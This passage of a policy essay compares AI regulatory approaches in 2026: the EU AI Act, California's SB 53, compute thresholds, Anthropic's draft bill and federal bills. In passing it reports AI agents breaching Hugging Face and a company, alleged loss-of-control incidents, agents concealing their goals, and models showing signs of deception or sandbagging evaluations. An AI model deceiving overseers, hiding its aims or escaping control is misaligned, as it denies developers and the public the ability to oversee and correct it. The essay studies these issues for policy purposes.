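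In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", and he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Faster research in one company is not yet the discontinuity that Narayanan described, and it may have limited effects if the rest of the economy adapts slowly. But a government that follows his advice would still need someone to watch for the discontinuity and a plan for what to do if it came, which amounts to an if-then rule.

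### What premature rules cost

A rule can also fail by coming too early. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The decision to withhold it did little harm because OpenAI could reverse it within months. If a legislature had passed a statute that defined dangerous models by GPT-2's abilities, the statute would have covered almost every later language model, including harmless ones.

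Biology offers an example of early caution that worked reasonably well. In 1974, leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines two years later and relaxed them as experience showed that the work was safer than many had feared. The restrictions delayed some research, but they didn't become a permanent burden, because officials could change them without a new law and scientists kept collecting evidence while the rules were in force.

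Lofgren and her colleagues, who opposed SB 1047, also worried that a law aimed at hypothetical risks could have unintended effects on American competitiveness. This concern is reasonable for expensive rules that bind only one country's developers, but it is much less convincing against a duty to report incidents, which would hardly determine which country leads in AI.

Attention is also limited, and Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of rogue superintelligent minds misdirects public concern, just as utopian promises do. He counts a surge of alarm about AI safety at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The surge in September 2026 had a factual basis, since it followed the breach of Hugging Face. Yet the UN panel's account of the breach partly supports his argument. The most immediate lesson was that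 people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which is easy to overlook in a debate about machines escaping human control. But the panel considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A policymaker would have to address both the neglect of cybersecurity and the problems with training.

### Whether earlier warnings led to action

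Some advocates of a pause think the time for if-then commitments has passed, and they propose retroactive ones instead. A developer would ask which events people in 2020 would have accepted as grounds for a pause, then act as if it had committed to pause if those events occurred. The list would probably have included deceptive behavior and a model pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least resemble both, and AI development has continued. When it is unclear whether a model has met a condition, these advocates would still pause, because they think a system only has to look potentially dangerous to justify pausing.

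The proposal exposes a weakness of conditional rules, since people can get used to each warning sign and raise the threshold for acting. But the agreement is imaginary, so its contents depend on who imagines it. Someone in 2020 who pictured a deceptive AI may have pictured one far more capable than the models that first showed signs of deception in laboratory tests. Conditions that people wrote down beforehand are better evidence, and their record is mixed. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, while Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

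Anthropic's later delay complicates the claim that warnings never bring a pause. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, until at least January 2027, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay very substantial and asked Congress for rules. Still, a six-week delay at one company is much less than the retroactive commitments would require, which is a halt until safety researchers agree on the necessary precautions and developers have put them in place.

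Campaigners also disagree about whether if-then commitments drew away political support that an immediate pause needed in 2023. Defenders of the commitments reply that governments had almost no interest in slowing AI down by either route. The question can't be settled, but support for any kind of slowdown was weak, so it is doubtful that a different slogan would have produced a pause.

Several dangers that lawmakers could once dismiss as speculative have since become at least partly testable. The responses have varied.

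| Danger | Earlier position | Later evidence | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 saw little evidence | In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices | The developers released the models with extra safeguards |
| Cyberattack | In 2024, even the best models were not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk | In 2026, models broke into a hardened simulated network without help | OpenAI limited access and added monitoring |
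| Agents acting outside human control | In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control | In July 2026, agents broke into a real company | California sued OpenAI, and Anthropic later delayed training |
| Human extinction | Narayanan and Kapoor rejected probability estimates | No accepted test | Campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence |

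Companies acted first in most of these cases, mainly by adding safeguards to models they then released. California's lawsuit came about four months after the Hugging Face breach. It concerns 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). A lawsuit can punish a careless developer and discourage others, but it comes after the harm, so it suits damage that a court can still measure and remedy.

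This record supports the argument from speed quite strongly. A real company was breached only five months after the finding that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time. The record can't settle the argument from irreversible harm. People have recovered from every incident that has served as a warning so far, which is encouraging, but this would also be true just before the first irreversible incident.

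## How current laws and bills combine tests and principles

Few laws rely on capabilities or principles alone. A developer can owe legal duties for a new AI model before anyone has tested it, because training it took a large amount of computation. Some uses of the model may also be illegal regardless of test results. The table shows how the main laws combine the two approaches.

| Law or policy | What triggers a duty | Main duty | Who judges compliance | How the rule can change |
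|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | Using AI for a listed purpose, such as social scoring | Don't do it | National authorities and courts | EU lawmakers amend the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "High-impact capabilities", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can change the compute figure without a new act |
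| UK principles of 2023 | Using AI in a field that a regulator already oversees | Obey existing law, which regulators apply in light of five principles | Existing regulators | Ministers can revise the policy without legislation |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | The developer first, then the state's attorney general | Developers revise their frameworks, and the legislature amends the law |
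| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developing frontier models, as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | The developer first, then state officials | Developers revise their frameworks, and the legislatures amend the laws |

### Rights and capabilities in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI because they violate people's rights. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies no matter how accurate the system is.

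For general-purpose models, the Act instead places extra duties on developers whose models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. Comparing every new model with the best ones would take a lot of work, so the EU presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on, for instance, its benchmark results or number of users. Whether the developer or the Commission has to argue first therefore depends on training compute, but evidence about the model can still change the outcome.

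A weakness of the definition is that it compares a model with its rivals rather than with a level of danger. A model that can break into company networks is at the frontier today, but in two years that ability may be ordinary, even if the networks are no safer. The compute presumption partly offsets this weakness because its threshold doesn't rise automatically with the frontier.

The Act describes the duties in general terms. Independent experts filled in the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can show more easily that it obeys the law. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to analyze four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and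 loss of control. Each company must define risk levels, mainly by what its models can do, and explain which levels it will accept.

The Code turns the companies' voluntary thresholds into evidence for a regulator. It also covers loss of control, which has no accepted test, so a company can't satisfy the Code just by reporting that its model passed its tests. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

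Other parts of the Act were delayed. The largest set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, and most of them were due in August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that would have told companies how to comply weren't ready. General duties that depend on somebody else to supply the details can leave companies not knowing what the law requires, as they still were almost two years after the Act became law.

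In the same agreement, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after users of xAI's Grok chatbot had made such images in large numbers. Evidence of harm prompted the ban, but applying it doesn't require further evidence, so a developer can't avoid it by showing that its system is bad at making the images.

### Britain's principles and Britain's tests

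In 2023, the British government set out five principles for AI without putting them into law: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the chance to contest a decision and get redress. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply them. The government considered legally requiring regulators to have regard to the principles, but decided to see how they worked without that requirement.

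The principles still help a regulator that already has power over a product. A medicines regulator can refuse a diagnostic tool whose maker can't explain how it was tested, because medical devices already need approval. The principles add much less for a general-purpose model, which no existing regulator has to approve. The UK Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

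Britain invested in testing instead. AISI produced some of the best evidence on what models can do, including the Zero Energy results, but the 2023 principles do not require anyone to act on its findings. Britain therefore has excellent tests and national principles but no rule connecting them. AISI's influence depends largely on whether developers cooperate and whether other governments use its results.

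### State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities pose such a risk, but the law doesn't set the threshold.

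Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

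*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies choose their own precautions because they know the most about their models. In return, they must disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use. The report calls the law a critical first step but recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Important open questions include which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

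Five of the report's authors have changed jobs since working on it. Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, which has to file them. These two moves are a reason to read the report's favorable view of the law with some care, though the report also lists a lot of unfinished work.

The concern about incident reports is well founded. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, says it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the breach.

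That omission matters more than an ordinary loophole because the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence before a catastrophe, and an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of evidence lawmakers need. The breach became public anyway, but a smaller one might not. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), California lawmakers now want to review the law, less than a year after it took effect.

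The laws also let a company rewrite its framework, including any promise to pause. Under SB 53, the company only has to publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law therefore works well for catching a company that violates its framework but does little to stop it from lowering its standards.

### Whether 10²⁶ operations still identify the frontier

California's law covers a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. He attributed this to rapid progress in training methods and added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

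A difference in how operations are counted does not explain the result. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the company's figure also includes those later stages.

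Anthropic probably still falls under the law. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the limit, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But SB 53 requires a public report only when a company releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could release a model below the limit without a report, even if it outperformed every rival. The law wouldn't apply at all to a competitor that kept all of its models below 10²⁶.

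The EU's limit is a tenth of California's, so a model that used half of California's figure would still use five times the EU's limit. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate data. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without data generation and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it. California's limit lies between these totals, so whether the model exceeds it could depend on how officials read the law.

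A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. In an example from Anthropic's policy, developers triple the efficiency of their methods each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. About a month later, it could do so with fewer operations than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Whether lawmakers should lower the limit depends on its purpose. A limit meant to identify dangerous models should fall as methods improve, because the same dangerous ability takes less computation each year, while a limit meant to cover only the leading developers should rise as their training runs grow. If efficiency and computing power each triple every year, as in the policy's figures, a limit that started at 10²⁶ would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years for the first purpose and 9 × 10²⁶ for the second.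 These differ by a factor of 81, so one limit can't serve both purposes for long.

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they help decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and that the government impose restrictions only if the tests find any. Without a threshold, startups would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Alternatives such as counting a model's users or measuring its effects are often worse because they only work after release.

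If, hypothetically, developers released 3,000 models a year and a full set of tests cost $1 million per model, testing them all would cost $3 billion. Testing only the 30 models above a compute threshold would cost $30 million. Officials could instead run a $1,000 benchmark on all 3,000 and fully test the 60 with the best scores, for a total of $63 million. This would catch a small but very capable model that the compute threshold would miss, at about twice the cost of the compute filter but only 2% of the cost of testing every model.

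The benchmark can't fully replace the compute limit, because it needs a finished model and a developer could make its model score badly to avoid regulation. Training compute is known in advance and is harder to disguise. A sensible law could use both, requiring full testing after either a large training run or a high score. Transformer suggested something close to this, adding models whose capabilities match those of models above the limit. Kaplan's disclosure supports this remedy more clearly than any other, and the EU's power to designate smaller models already allows it.

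The disclosure is a bigger problem for enforcing an international agreement by monitoring computing power. BackslashN worries that a secret project might need much less hardware than the designers of such agreements assumed. The risk depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, which Anthropic has not published. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a government might learn more from a company's total computing power than from the size of any one training run.

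Laboratories have proposed a different technical measure that has a similar weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their loss was nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points below it.

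A limit on loss could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may make models harder to align. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to its own development, along with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This approach would track the danger more closely, but it would be much harder to write into a statute than a threshold number of operations.

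### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's central rule would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

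The figures in Anthropic's draft come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for. A high figure in SB 53 only exempts companies from planning for smaller dangers, but in the draft the figures determine when the government may act. The draft also replaces a "material" risk with an "imminent" one, which is much harder to show.

Suppose evaluators found that a model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point. That is an average of 100 more deaths a year, twice the draft's figure. But there would be a 99% chance that the model caused no such attack that year, and officials might be unable to name anyone who was planning one. A developer could reasonably argue that the danger was not imminent, and by the time it was, an attacker might already have the instructions.

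*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes further obstacles to blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

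The independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But they could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The condition on payment doesn't prevent this, because a developer that disliked this year's report could hire a different evaluator next year.

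Anthropic has good reason to fear a government with broad power to block models, because the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of Claude. An official who could stop a release on vague grounds might use that power to punish a company for a political disagreement. An independent court would protect against this, but Congress could provide that protection without making the government wait for a ruling before it acts. For example, Congress could let the government halt a release for two weeks on credible evidence and require a court to approve any extension.

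The draft would also override the three state laws, and it would not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the rules. This rigidity is odd because the company that proposed the draft has often revised its own policy to keep up with changes in the technology.

Hashim also finds improvements over the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, including better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

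### Three federal bills with different ways of stopping a model

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers than Anthropic did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from June, when a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

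| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards, and the government can still block the model |
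| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

FRONTIER follows the usual approach of letting a developer release a model unless the government finds that it is dangerous. MONITOR instead requires the developer to wait for permission, so the model stays unreleased while officials are undecided. Hashim and colleagues consider MONITOR's approach close to what the Trump administration already does in practice. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A statute would make such arrangements more predictable, because a new administration couldn't simply drop them.

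The SAFE AI Act combines the most elements. Its tests would come before a company used a model internally as well as before release, which matters because some of the most dangerous conduct so far involved models that were not yet on sale. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI, the federal testing body that OpenAI also wants at the center of national rules, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. It could in effect ban AI research that runs without people, even if no one had shown that it was causing harm.

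The bill also contains an emergency power, which Jacobs described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic's draft has a similar standard but no other, while the SAFE AI Act would use this one only for emergencies and deal with slower dangers through its ordinary safety standards.

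The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If progress continued at the pace the UN panel reported, the software tasks that AI can complete would be 6 to 23 times as long by then. Companies and officials need time, since the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards that don't exist yet. Congress could shorten the wait for duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents and keeping records.

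All of these dates depend on a law that Congress has not passed. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The earlier proposal to override state laws could also return. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) still describes it as a bipartisan draft that could conflict with California's next plans.

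### Limits on development before any harm

On December 7, California legislators introduced several bills that go beyond SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of them. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would build on the existing law, and Mowshowitz expects something like it to pass. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would slow AI development directly. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

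SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that a developer uses for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government could also limit AI capabilities or how fast they grow, and could change the limits over time. These rules follow from the principle in the bill's title, and none would require evidence that a model had caused harm or could cause it.

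The delay could have a large effect. If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and has to wait three months before using one for research, each generation could help with only half of the work on the next. The limit on computing power is less certain to have a lasting effect. A developer restricted to using 40% of its computing power for research could do twice as much research after doubling its data centers, so officials would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the pace steady. They would also have to decide which work counts as research, since the same AI agents may both fix customers' software and improve the next model.

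Mowshowitz expects very good objections to SB 27's main provisions and would not have supported the bill a year ago, when he would have worried about clumsy or excessive enforcement. He supports it now because he believes AI may be able to improve itself within a year. People who reject this forecast will see little reason to accept its drawbacks. But the bill is easier to correct than a ban, because officials could relax the limits if the danger turned out to be smaller than the bill's supporters fear.

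*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Senate had three AI proposals: a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and an emergency shutdown bill from Kennedy. It also reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

A ban on superintelligence would need a capability threshold to work, even though it looks like the purest case of a principle-based rule. Somebody would have to decide whether a system outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, and no one can test that until the system exists, which the ban is supposed to prevent. Enforcement would therefore have to begin earlier, based on something officials can observe during development, such as how much computing power a company uses or how much of its research AI does without people. Lawmakers would again have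 to choose a stand-in for capability, and much more would depend on their choice.
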